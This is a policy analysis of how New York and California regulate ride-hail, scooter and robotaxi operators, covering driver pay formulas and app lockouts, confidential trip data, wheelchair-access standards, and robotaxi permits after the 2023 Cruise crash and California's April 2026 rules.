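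minimum pay = (miles × mileage rate ÷ distance utilization) + (minutes × time rate ÷ time utilization)

The current minimum pay rates took effect on March 1, 2026, and include an adjustment for utilization, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's (TLC) *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). The driver of an ordinary car earns at least $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute. For TLC's standard example, a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the driver must receive at least $9.62 for distance and $20.43 for time, or $30.05 in total. Without the utilization adjustment, the minimum would be about $17.48. The $12.57 difference covers miles and minutes when the driver has no passenger.

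Until 2025, TLC recalculated the utilization rate in its pay formula every January. The formula used 58 percent if the previous year's utilization was at least 53 percent, and the actual figure if it was lower. A company could therefore save a lot by keeping utilization from falling below 53 percent. For a trip with basic pay of $20, it had to pay $34.48 the next year if utilization was 53 percent, but $38.46, or 11.5 percent more, if utilization was 52 percent.

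The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) expected the companies to keep utilization up mainly by taking on fewer new drivers. According to its *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), the companies kept adding drivers and instead locked out people who were already working, in 2019 and again in 2024. A driver could start a shift, complete several trips and then be locked out of the app.

A small number of lockouts was enough to affect utilization. Suppose drivers log a million hours in a year and carry passengers for 520,000 of them, or 52 percent. If the companies remove 20,000 hours of waiting time and the number of trips stays the same, utilization rises to 53.1 percent. The companies avoid the higher rate, while drivers sit in their cars unpaid. The recorded passenger trips were real, but the companies had changed which waiting hours counted.

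TLC voted unanimously in June 2025 to change the rules, effective August 1. The commission calculated new utilization rates of 53.3 percent for time and 68.5 percent for distance, using records from May 2023 through April 2024, the most recent twelve months without lockouts. It could use that period only because it already held the older records. The original 58 percent had come from a limited sample that the companies supplied before regular reporting began.

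The new rates stay fixed until TLC changes them through public rulemaking. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access to its app on a given day, and once a driver logs in, it must leave the app open for at least 16 hours. There are exceptions for misconduct and for drivers who reach the legal limit on driving hours. Each violation carries a $500 fine. Companies must also report the vehicle's position at least every 60 seconds while the driver is available, and give a reason whenever a driver becomes unavailable. "Supply management" is one of the listed reasons.

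Uber and Lyft objected that the city was interfering with how they run their businesses. Lyft predicted that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and eventually lower drivers' incomes. TLC replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence for them. The companies' complaint has some merit, because TLC also limits what they can do about idle drivers. But under the old formula they could also raise utilization in other ways, such as promoting shared rides, and shared rides fell by about 95 percent after February 2019.

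The change did not raise pay on every trip. The table shows pay for the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's (TLC's) standard trip and for a hypothetical faster one, using the rates in TLC's *Driver Pay Rates* and the 2026 notice.

| Minimum pay, ordinary car | March–July 2025 | From August 2025 | From March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 miles in 30 minutes | $28.76 | $29.08 | $30.05 |
| 15 miles in 30 minutes | $39.36 | $38.39 | $39.68 |

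Under the August 2025 rates, trips faster than about 19 miles an hour paid less than in July. Fixing the utilization rate also gives companies less reason to keep drivers busy, because a good or bad year no longer changes the formula automatically.

The rules against lockouts rely on the companies' own explanations. A company that cited "violation of company rules" for a lockout would not have to give notice, so TLC needs drivers' complaints to check whether the reason is true. In a continuing dispute over who controls access to the apps, Lyft joined Uber in June 2026 in suing to block a separate city law that they said would force them to keep dangerous drivers, as BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reported.

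### California's confidential reports

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), a state agency, regulates ride-hail companies in California, and cities have little authority over them. Since 2013 the companies have had to send the CPUC an annual report with information about every trip. At first the CPUC let them file these reports confidentially, so cities could not use them to find out how much traffic Uber and Lyft added to local streets.

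The CPUC ended the presumption of confidentiality in 2020. It argued that the case for secrecy had weakened because few viable competitors remained in the industry, and that public interest in the data had grown. The companies then filed motions each year to keep trip data secret. In August 2025 the commission ordered them to publish most of the data from 2021 to 2024, with the rounding and redactions described above, and to follow the same rules in later years.

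Lyft asked for a rehearing, and on October 31, 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission suspended most of Decision 25-08-035. The commission's *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035* (2026), issued in July, accepted one of Lyft's main arguments. The commission concluded that, after finding the trip data to be a trade secret, it should not have weighed the public interest in disclosure against the companies' interest in secrecy. Once a company has shown that its data is a trade secret, California law allows disclosure only where secrecy would conceal fraud or cause an injustice, and whoever wants the data must show this with specific facts. The commission will also reconsider whether trip data involves a legally protected privacy interest and, if so, whether rounding the trip times protects it enough.

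As a result, the regulator receives the reports, but as of that order the public still could not see most of the trip data from 2021 onward. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their customers' locations from competitors. But secrecy means fewer people can check the data, and California's experience suggests that the regulator alone did not check it well.

### Finding false and missing data

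The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local planning agency, obtained the public versions of the 2020 reports and checked each company's figures against each other. In *Reporting Compliance & Integrity*, the agency describes finding 61 million completed Lyft trips in one report and 111 million in another. Uber's list of individual trips added up to 1.62 billion miles, while its totals by driver and day came to 0.66 billion.

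Some figures could not have been right under any definition. Uber's trip list showed 59 million hours of driving to pickups and carrying passengers, but another Uber report gave 47 million hours for the same drivers, even though that total included waiting time. The analysts also plotted trips per day and noticed that the first two weeks of March 2020 were missing from Uber's trip list. The gap came before the local lockdown orders, so the pandemic did not explain it.

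Checks like these need no access to the company's systems, but they show only that at least one figure is wrong, not which one. They also cannot distinguish a false report from a careless one. The analysts attributed many of the problems to the CPUC, which sometimes gave unclear instructions and had no proper quality control. CPUC staff had prepared the public versions, so Lyft's originals may have been more complete than what the analysts saw. Redaction also made checking harder. In the 2021 reports, only 28 percent of Uber's required public data and 30 percent of Lyft's was visible. The few totals that the analysts could still compare agreed much better than the year before.

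Figures can also be consistent without being comparable between companies. San Francisco Public Press' *California Failed to Consistently Track Ride Hailing Harassment and Assault Complaints* found that the CPUC had let Uber and Lyft interpret the assault reporting rules very differently. The commission gave the reports to the journalists and ordered the companies to supply their definitions two days later. A company that defined assault broadly would appear more dangerous than one that defined it narrowly, even if their passengers had the same experiences.

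Companies sometimes openly refuse to hand over data. In an initial decision in December 2020, a CPUC judge fined Uber $59 million for withholding information about sexual assaults. Uber called the action punitive, and ABC News' *California hits Uber with $59 million fine over sex assault data* (2020) quoted its warning that other companies would become less willing to publish safety reports. The CPUC said it would work with Uber to anonymize survivors' information, which suggests that a safer way of submitting the data might have avoided part of the dispute.

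An authority can see when a company refuses to hand over data, but to catch a false report that is complete and consistent, it needs evidence from outside the company. San Francisco's scooter inspections and test rentals provide some, as do residents' complaints. New York drivers can compare their pay for a trip with the amount given by TLC's online pay calculator. San Francisco's analysts wanted to compare revenue from the city's tax on ride-hail trips with the reported fares, but the public reports left out the fares. Even a good comparison of totals would miss a single crucial omission, such as the crash footage that the robotaxi company Cruise withheld from California regulators in 2023.

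## Can permits make operators serve people they would otherwise leave out?

Even complete and honest records describe only the service a company chooses to offer. In May 2018, an advocacy group made about a hundred requests through the Uber and Lyft apps in New York City for vehicles that riders can enter without leaving their wheelchairs. The apps had none available 70 percent of the time, according to New York Lawyers for the Public Interest's *Left Behind* (2018). Three smaller ride-hail companies in the city offered no accessible service.

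### Why operators leave people out

A wheelchair-accessible car costs more to buy, run and insure than an ordinary one. Uber's *Advice Letter No. 40A* (2026), a filing with the California regulator, also states that accessible trips make up less than 1 percent of demand. But low demand is partly a result of poor service. If only ten of a city's 5,000 ride-hail cars have ramps, the nearest one may be 40 minutes away. Wheelchair users then stop opening the app, so the company records few requests.

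Scooter companies have a similar reason to avoid distant neighborhoods, where a scooter earns less than it does on a busy downtown street. *Mobility for the People* (Brown, Howell and Creger, 2022) cites a study of Austin in which about 80 percent of residents had effectively no access to a shared scooter.

American disability law has not ensured that ride-hail companies serve wheelchair users. On August 27, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Lyft in a lawsuit over wheelchair accessibility. A disability group from Yonkers, New York, had argued that Lyft broke the law by limiting where it offered accessible vehicles (News 12, *Federal appeals court sides with Lyft in wheelchair accessibility lawsuit*, 2026). The lower court had concluded that the changes the plaintiffs proposed would not produce the service they wanted, so the appeals judges held that the changes "could not be found reasonable"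 (quoted in Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Affirms Ruling Dismissing ADA, State, City Law Claims Against Lyft*, 2026). The National Council on Disability (2026), a federal agency, counts only about ten US cities where ride-hail apps provide accessible vehicles.

Cities and states have used four kinds of access condition against this:

- A quota requires a fixed share of an operator's vehicles or trips to be accessible.
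- A waiting-time standard requires the operator to reach a given share of riders within a given number of minutes.
- A refundable fee adds a charge to every trip and lets operators that meet a standard keep the money.
- A placement duty requires the operator to keep some of its vehicles in named districts.

### New York's quota and its alternative

In December 2017, the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates ride-hailing, adopted a quota for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Each base, a company licensed to dispatch hired cars, had to send 5 percent of its trips to these vehicles in the first year and 25 percent from the fifth year on, without charging more for them. A trip counted even if the passenger had not asked for a ramp. In its *Notice of Promulgation of Rules* (2017), the agency reasoned that accessible cars in regular use for all passengers would be nearby when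 a wheelchair user needed one.

The fine for missing the quota was small. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *FHV Accessibility Trip Percentage Rule FAQ* gives the example of a base that should have sent 5,000 of its 100,000 trips to accessible vehicles but sent only 2,500. It owes $1,250, or 50 cents for each missing trip. Only a base that fell below half of its quota risked losing its license, so a base could meet half of the quota and pay the fine for the rest.

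Uber, Lyft and Via sued New York City over its wheelchair requirements in April 2018. They argued that the rule could cost $1 billion and that its 25 percent quota was arbitrary and did not reflect what riders wanted (WNYC, *Uber, Lyft, Via Sue City Over Wheelchair Requirements*, 2018). An advocate replied that the suit proved the companies didn't care about equal access. The two sides settled within two months, agreeing that a company could choose to meet a waiting-time standard instead of the quota (Eno Center for Transportation, *New York City and TNCs Settle on Performance Measures for Accessible Service*, 2018).

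Bases that chose the waiting-time standard instead of the quota accounted for 99 percent of trips, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *FHV Compliance with Wheelchair Accessibility Requirements* (2019). Of the 156 bases that remained subject to the quota, only 34 met it in the first six months. Uber, Lyft and Via met the first waiting-time standard, which required serving 60 percent of requests in under 15 minutes and 90 percent in under 30.

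TLC tightened the standard in January 2025 with a rule that requires each dispatcher to serve at least 90 percent of requests in under 10 minutes, measured over a calendar year. A dispatcher that misses the target has 30 days to comply before TLC may withdraw its approval, which would put the company back under the 25 percent quota. New York Evening Mail's *Wheelchair users face double wait times for Uber, Lyft rides* quotes Uber's spokesman as saying that more than 10 percent of the company's trips in 2025 used accessible vehicles. If Uber lost its approval, it might have to more than double that share, a far more serious threat than a fine of 50 cents a trip.

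In May 2019, about half of the riders who asked Uber or Lyft for an accessible vehicle waited longer than 15 minutes. By December 2023, fewer than 4 percent did, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission. The number of licensed accessible for-hire vehicles rose from 263 at the end of 2018 to nearly 6,000 in 2023. The City of New York counted 7,439 active ones in fiscal year 2025, though the number fell by 4 percent during that year.

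The waiting-time standard does not deserve all the credit. In August 2018 the city stopped issuing new licenses for ordinary for-hire cars but kept issuing them for accessible ones, so a driver who wanted a new license had a strong reason to buy a car with a ramp. TLC credits both the freeze and the standard, and its figures can't separate their effects. The freeze may also explain how so many drivers of accessible cars could make a living. Those cars made 18 million trips in 2023. Gothamist's *NYC taxi riders with disabilities say changes to city program may mean* gives TLC's estimate of 55,000 requests a month for accessible for-hire vehicles. That would be less than 4 percent of the trips, so nearly all the passengers in accessible cars had not asked for one.

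Uber and Lyft served about half of requests within 15 minutes in May 2019 and about three-quarters in June, the month TLC used to judge them. They may have made a special effort for the test, or TLC may have calculated the two figures differently. TLC now measures a whole year, which makes a brief effort less useful.

The standard also leaves out requests that the rider cancels within 10 minutes. Suppose 1,000 people request an accessible car, 100 cancel early because the app predicts a long wait, and 810 of the other 900 get a car in under 10 minutes. The company meets the 90 percent standard, although only 81 percent of the 1,000 got a car that quickly. People who never manage to make a request don't count either. In 2019 TLC found that some apps offered accessible cars only to riders who had changed their account settings, and that some bases told customers to email a dispatcher.

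Wheelchair users still wait longer than other riders. In February 2026 New York Lawyers for the Public Interest reported that their waits were about twice as long. Uber's spokesman put the difference at roughly two minutes and argued that the time spent boarding and securing a wheelchair can affect the measurement, because it comes before the driver starts the trip in the app. TLC's 2025 rule should help settle the dispute, because it requires companies to report when the car reaches the pickup point. Even if the advocates are right, service is far better than what they found in 2018.

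### California's refundable fee

California pays companies to improve accessible service instead of ordering them to provide it. Since July 2019, ride-hail companies have had to collect ten cents on every trip in the state. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *TNC Access for All Program* (2026), a company can keep the fees it collected in a county, up to the amount it spent on accessible service there that quarter, if the service met the commission's standards. The commission calls the amount kept an offset. Unclaimed fees go into a fund for local transport agencies, which pay other providers to offer accessible rides. In 2025 the state extended the program until January 1, 2032, according to the commission.

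The original test for an offset was weak. A company could qualify by completing one more accessible trip than in the previous quarter, as Streetsblog California's *California Seeks to Improve Wheelchair Service on Uber, Lyft* (2021) pointed out. A company that completed 100 of 200 requests in one quarter and 101 of 400 in the next would have passed, even though its completion rate had fallen from 50% to about 25%.

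The commission replaced that test with percentages that rise over eight quarters from a company's first claim in a county. The California Public Utilities Commission's *TNC Access for All Advice Letter 37A Disposition* (2026) lists these percentages. The table shows the final level, which now applies to Uber in both counties where it makes claims.

| Counties | 75% of completed trips must arrive within | 90% of completed trips must arrive within | Share of requests the company must complete |
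|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 75% |
| 18 others, including Los Angeles and San Diego | 25 minutes | 50 minutes | 70% |
| The remaining 39 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 60% |

The company must also complete more trips than in the previous quarter or in the same quarter a year earlier.

In the third quarter of 2025, Uber completed 79.1 percent of requests in San Francisco, and 81.7 percent of the completed trips arrived within 15 minutes. It completed 4,226 trips, up from 4,129 in the previous quarter. The commission let it keep $573,101 for San Francisco and $242,431 for neighboring San Mateo County.

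Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of Uber's San Francisco requests that led to a ride within 15 minutes, about 65 percent. New York requires 90 percent within 10 minutes, although its measure excludes early cancellations. Uber objects that the completion rate understates the service riders experience, because they often send several requests before taking one trip.

A company can also earn an exemption from the fee, but the wording of the standard led to a dispute. The statute refers to response times for 80 percent of requested trips, but the commission counted only completed trips. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected that a company could then qualify while completing only 61 percent of requests. Out of 100 requests, it could complete 61, reach 49 of those riders on time, and qualify. Streetsblog California's *The Controversy Over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service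 by Uber and Lyft* (2022) reported that disability advocates asked the commission to reconsider.

The program's main result is a 2.4-fold increase in completed accessible trips, from 37,879 in the year to June 2023 to 91,056 in the year to June 2024 (California Public Utilities Commission, *2024 Annual Benchmark Report*, 2025). But at the start of the second year, the commission began requiring companies to report data from every county, whether or not they were claiming offsets there, so some of the new trips may be trips that companies had not reported before. Completion rates peaked at 76 percent in 2022 and averaged only 60 percent in the year to June 2024, as one would expect if the new data came from places with weaker service.

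In San Francisco, Uber completed 1,559 of 2,344 requests for accessible rides (67 percent) in the third quarter of 2022, according to SFMTA's *2.3 Accessible Emerging Private Passenger Services*. In the first quarter of 2026 it completed 4,793 trips, or 80 percent of requests. Part of the growth probably came from recovery after the pandemic. In Los Angeles, accessible cars took 12 minutes longer to arrive than ordinary ones in 2019 and 15 minutes longer in 2022.

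The service is also expensive. Each trip cost the companies an average of $158.49 in the year to June 2024, so it took the fees from almost 1,600 ordinary trips to pay for one accessible trip. Uber said it paid more than $3.1 million to companies with accessible vehicles in the first quarter of 2026 and would invest less if it could not recover some of the cost.

For that quarter, Uber claimed offsets in only two of California's 58 counties. A company that offers no accessible service in a county loses little, because riders pay the fee and the company only passes it on. The unclaimed money goes to other providers, and in July 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved $15.4 million for 17 local agencies. In the year to June 2024, local programs completed 62 percent of requests for immediate rides and 88 percent of rides booked in advance.

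### Scooters in named districts

The usual access condition for scooters and shared bicycles requires companies to place vehicles in districts they would otherwise neglect. Brown and colleagues collected information on 239 American programs and studied five cities in detail to find out how common such rules were and whether they worked.

They found that 30 percent of the programs required companies to serve particular areas, 36 percent required a way to rent without a smartphone, 33 percent required cash payment and 32 percent required reduced fares. Only 26 percent required service in several languages, and 5 percent required adapted vehicles for riders with disabilities. These rules depend on each other, since a scooter outside someone's door is no use to a person with neither a bank card nor a smartphone. Many cities that required reduced fares did not set the price, so a token discount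 might have met the requirement.

Cities seldom acted on what they learned. Although 83 percent of programs required companies to share data, only 27 percent published evaluations, and only 15 percent rewarded companies for meeting equity requirements or penalized them for failing to. Cities had rarely collected the data the researchers needed to find out which requirements led to better results. Most measured where the scooters were, but few counted trips by people with low-income passes, so a city could not tell whether a district's residents or commuters were riding the scooters. A city with an AI assistant could make the same mistake by checking that the assistant offers ten languages but not whether people who use those languages get correct answers.

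The researchers recommend that cities reward operators for results, assign staff to manage the program, and publish evaluations. Each requirement should serve a stated goal and have its own data for checking whether it works. They found that few cities asked residents about their needs before starting. In one assessment in Portland, Oregon, 55 percent of residents had no driver's license, so a scooter company that required one would have excluded most of them. Smaller cities may find it harder to follow this advice, because companies can more easily refuse their terms.

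Some evidence suggests that placement requirements affect where companies put scooters. The Federal Highway Administration's *Micromobility Regulations and Permitting Equity Synthesis* (2023) summarizes a 2019 master's thesis that compared three cities. In Nashville and San Diego, companies were less likely to redistribute scooters to disadvantaged areas. In Portland, which required companies to place scooters in the city's disadvantaged eastern part, they were more likely to do so. This is only suggestive, since the cities can differ in many other ways. Portland also waived fees and raised fleet caps during the pandemic, and scooter use rose sharply in one of the city's priority areas.

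Adapted vehicles have received less attention. Seattle allowed companies a larger fleet if they provided adapted vehicles. San Francisco asked companies for a plan developed with community input, which is easier to deliver than the vehicles themselves.

### Which designs changed service

The waiting-time standard has the strongest evidence, although New York's license freeze helped it. It measures something riders notice, and missing it could cost a company far more than a small fine. The quota changed little at the small bases that remained under it, but the threat of it probably helped. The 25 percent figure now looks higher than necessary. *NYC TLC Meeting*, published by AutoMarketplace in late 2025, quotes TLC's claim that the companies reach 90 percent of riders within 10 minutes with a much smaller share of accessible trips. The companies' objection to the quota therefore had some merit,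 but it took the quota to get them to accept a standard.

California's refundable fee seems to have improved service in San Francisco and San Mateo, where Uber was willing to meet the standards, but it seems to have done much less to bring companies into other counties. Placement requirements can change where scooters are parked, but there is little evidence about who rides them.

Some requirements mostly produced paperwork. To claim an offset in California, a company must meet the service standards, but it can satisfy most of the other criteria by submitting documents. One of those criteria covers outreach to people with disabilities. Lyft reported 104 outreach efforts in a year and Uber reported 40, mostly emails and phone calls. The commission concluded that it needed better data to judge whether they had any effect. Seamless Bay Area's *California's Access for All program* notes that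 many people still do not know the service exists.

### Wheelchair users and robotaxis

Driverless taxis can make travel easier for blind riders, because no driver can refuse their guide dogs, but harder for wheelchair users who need a driver to lower the ramp and secure the chair. The National Council on Disability warned in June 2026 that the new robotaxi fleets lacked accessible vehicles.

In March 2026 the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board asked the city to act before Waymo's service began there. Its letter, *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), proposes that at least 10 percent of the fleet be wheelchair-accessible at all hours, with waits equal to those for other cars. It also calls for a disability hotline, regular audits, annual reports on complaints, a means of enforcement, and an accessible alternative, such as a van with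 a driver, for people who cannot use a standard robotaxi. New York's experience suggests that the waiting-time standard would matter more than the quota. The difficulty for San Diego is that the state, not the city, authorizes robotaxi services.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists 29 supporters of Waymo's expansion, including the National Federation of the Blind of California, the Foundation Fighting Blindness and the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired. Waymo's new features include a way for riders to sound the horn to find the car. The commission approved the expansion in August 2026. It requires Waymo's safety measures to be accessible to passengers with disabilities, including those with limited mobility, but the requirements it lists for the safety plan do not include a minimum number of accessible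 vehicles or a maximum wait.

California's ten-cent fee does not fill this gap because it applies to ride-hail companies, and the commission does not classify robotaxi services as ride-hail. The state collects ten cents less for accessible rides whenever a passenger takes a Waymo instead of an Uber.

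## What happened when the permit holder's driver was an AI system?

A robotaxi company in California needs approval from two state agencies before it can charge for driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and when the cars may drive without a person at the wheel. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in them. Cities issue neither permit. Because software does the driving, many of the permit conditions are in effect requirements for how an AI system behaves.

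### Two permits for one taxi

The California DMV approves the operating domain. Under its current rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must describe the domain and certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The DMV approves a complete application if the company's testing satisfies it that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The company needs a new approval to add a type of road, cover a new area, change its hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so the state, unlike cities with scooter permits, has no regular renewal at which to rewrite the conditions.

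The CPUC's permit concerns passengers. The company must hold the DMV permit and insurance and submit a passenger safety plan. The plan explains how riders will find the right car, how they can reach a person during the trip, and what the company will do if someone outside the car threatens them.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, went through both the DMV and the CPUC to extend its service to more of Northern and Southern California. The DMV approved the larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, on November 21, 2025. Waymo sent its revised safety plan to the CPUC on January 28, 2026, and the public had until February 17 to respond. On May 1 the CPUC's staff asked how Waymo would keep unaccompanied minors out of its cars and protect riders during a major disruption. Waymo answered on May 15, and nobody protested the answer. The staff approved the plan on August 14, allowing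 Waymo to begin charging for rides in the new areas that day.

The California Public Utilities Commission gives the dates of Waymo's earlier requests, which show how much the second step can vary.

| Waymo's request | Sent to the CPUC | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Part of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
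| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

The commission itself had to decide the first request, but staff can approve later changes that fall within what it has already authorized, which limits what an opponent can achieve. In early 2026 San Diego's public transport agency protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco as an example. It also wanted local governments to have a say. Staff rejected the protest because policy objections do not count when a request follows existing rules. They added that the DMV was responsible for safe driving on public roads and that local control belonged in a separate proceeding.

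This division of work meant that nobody fully considered the outage, which was San Diego's best evidence. The DMV had approved the new area a month earlier, and the CPUC's staff considered the outage only as a matter of rider safety.

San Francisco officials had made a related complaint about Waymo's first approval. In comments that SFMTA published, they objected that the CPUC was approving the service because the safety plan was complete, under a decision it had adopted before any driverless cars operated in the city. Waymo answers such complaints by saying that the commission has already declined to give cities a veto, because that would create a patchwork of local rules. A company that follows the published requirements has a fair claim to an approval, but the requirements are weak because they mostly call for descriptions of the company's procedures and set no result that it must reach.

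### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco in 2023. That August the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. InsideEVs reported that the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On October 2, at about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and fled. The pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

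A human driver caused the first collision, and stopping hard was the right response. The serious error came afterwards, when the software made a maneuver that is sensible after most collisions. A list of prohibited acts would probably have omitted it, because few people would have thought of it beforehand.

At a meeting the next day, Cruise's representatives showed the DMV and the California Highway Patrol video from the car that ended at its first stop, and they did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. Cruise later hired a law firm, which blamed poor judgment by the company's leaders and bad internet connections during the meetings with officials, and found no proof of a deliberate attempt to mislead.

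The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also had to ask for the full video. A staff member stated in a declaration to the commission that it arrived on October 19, in reply to a data request sent two weeks earlier, and that Cruise had never offered it. The DMV had already held the footage for six days, so the two agencies that shared responsibility for Cruise had been working from different evidence.

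On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Under the second ground, the omission was itself a breach, so the DMV did not have to show that it had made the pedestrian's injuries worse.

The California DMV suspended, rather than revoked, two of Cruise's permits, one for deployment and one for driverless testing, and told the company how to apply for reinstatement (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It left a third permit, for testing with a safety driver, in force. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, uses both "suspended" and "revoked". In a companion order, the DMV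 explained that it included the test cars, although none had been in the crash, because they might also lack the ability to respond safely to a pedestrian.

Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and kept the technology for driver assistance in its own cars.

Losing its permit ended Cruise's driverless service in California. The fines came later and would not have mattered much to a General Motors subsidiary. In December 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for incomplete information and misleading public comments. The CPUC later imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders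 Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, obtained $1.5 million for an incomplete crash report, according to Chapman (2024) in *NHTSA*.

### Why suspension alone was a weak tool

Until 2026 the DMV could formally punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. When Cruise's cars began blocking streets in August 2023, the department could stop the whole driverless service, do nothing, or ask Cruise to cooperate voluntarily. It asked and Cruise agreed, but Cruise could presumably have changed its mind, and another company might have refused.

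A regulator whose only sanction is severe will probably use it rarely. According to the committee's paper, the DMV had taken action against just two robotaxi developers. One was Pony.ai, which lost its permission to test without a driver after its test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The car crashed because a small rounding discrepancy made the system shut itself off. Pony.ai corrected the code at once, and NHTSA considered that sufficient.

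Halving Cruise's fleet did not prevent the October crash. A smaller fleet drives fewer miles and so encounters fewer unusual situations, but every remaining car runs the same software with the same faults. Scooter fleets are different, because one rider's bad parking is hardly evidence of how the next rider will park. A fleet cap limits the harm from a software fault but doesn't correct it, so a regulator also needs to be able to keep the software out of situations it handles badly.

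### The April 2026 rules

The California DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, after almost two years of drafts and public comments. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. They allow driverless heavy trucks, which California had prohibited.

Under the rules, a company must drive 50,000 miles on public roads with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, though most of those miles may come from other states. To extend an existing operating domain, an ordinary robotaxi company must drive 25,000 test miles. The applicant also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Sidley's *California Finalizes a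 New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case.

The DMV can now impose restrictions short of suspension. It may cut the number of cars in an area, bar them from certain places, roads or weather conditions, shorten their operating hours, or require a person in the car. Normally it must give 30 days' notice, but if it finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose the restriction immediately. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing and must get one within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or a staff member the director appoints, so a company that disputes the finding argues its case first to the agency that made it.

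San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments had supported these intermediate powers in comments that SFMTA submitted in June 2025. But SFMTA complained that the DMV had accepted industry arguments and removed from the draft a requirement for a signal on the outside of the car to tell first responders when it would remain stopped. The city described firefighters reaching an overturned vehicle with injured people and finding several driverless cars stopped nearby. The final rules still require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. If officials send an electronic message closing an area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

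The new rules also let police issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the company, since a driverless car has no driver to ticket. This power began on July 1, 2026, according to the text of the rule and summaries by two law firms, Covington (*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026) and Sidley, though the Assembly committee's paper gives January 1, 2026.

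A notice carries no fine. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent, and the DMV may ask for video and sensor data. The committee's paper criticized the lack of penalties and warned that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The second criticism is only partly right, because an officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send it to both the DMV and the company. After a traffic stop, however, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the DMV depends on the company to report its own violation. Given what happened with Cruise, requiring the officer to send the DMV a copy in every case would be an easy improvement.

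### Counting the cars that stop

On December 20, 2025, a large power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. According to the committee's paper, the fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear its cars. The cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot, and Waymo has since updated the software to handle dark signals better.

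Stopping is a reasonable response when one car's software cannot interpret a situation. But when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason at the same moment, they block the streets that fire engines need. Testing each car separately would not have revealed this problem.

The state had poor information about such stops. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority had complained about 911 calls over robotaxis that stalled for minutes to hours. It suspected that the calls covered only a small fraction of the stops, since most occurred late at night and few people would think to call 911. The DMV knew of the incidents only from social media and news reports. Its 2018 rules required companies to file crash and disengagement reports during testing, but not once they had a deployment permit. The duty to report therefore ended when the service became large enough to matter,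 although the DMV continued to receive crash data in practice.

The April 2026 rules correct much of this. Companies in commercial service must report every crash, even if the federal government drops its own reporting requirement. They must also report their mileage each quarter, so the DMV can calculate rates as well as totals. They must report each immobilization, including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or stopped together with others from the same fleet. The rules were adopted in late April, so the first full quarter to report was July to September 2026.

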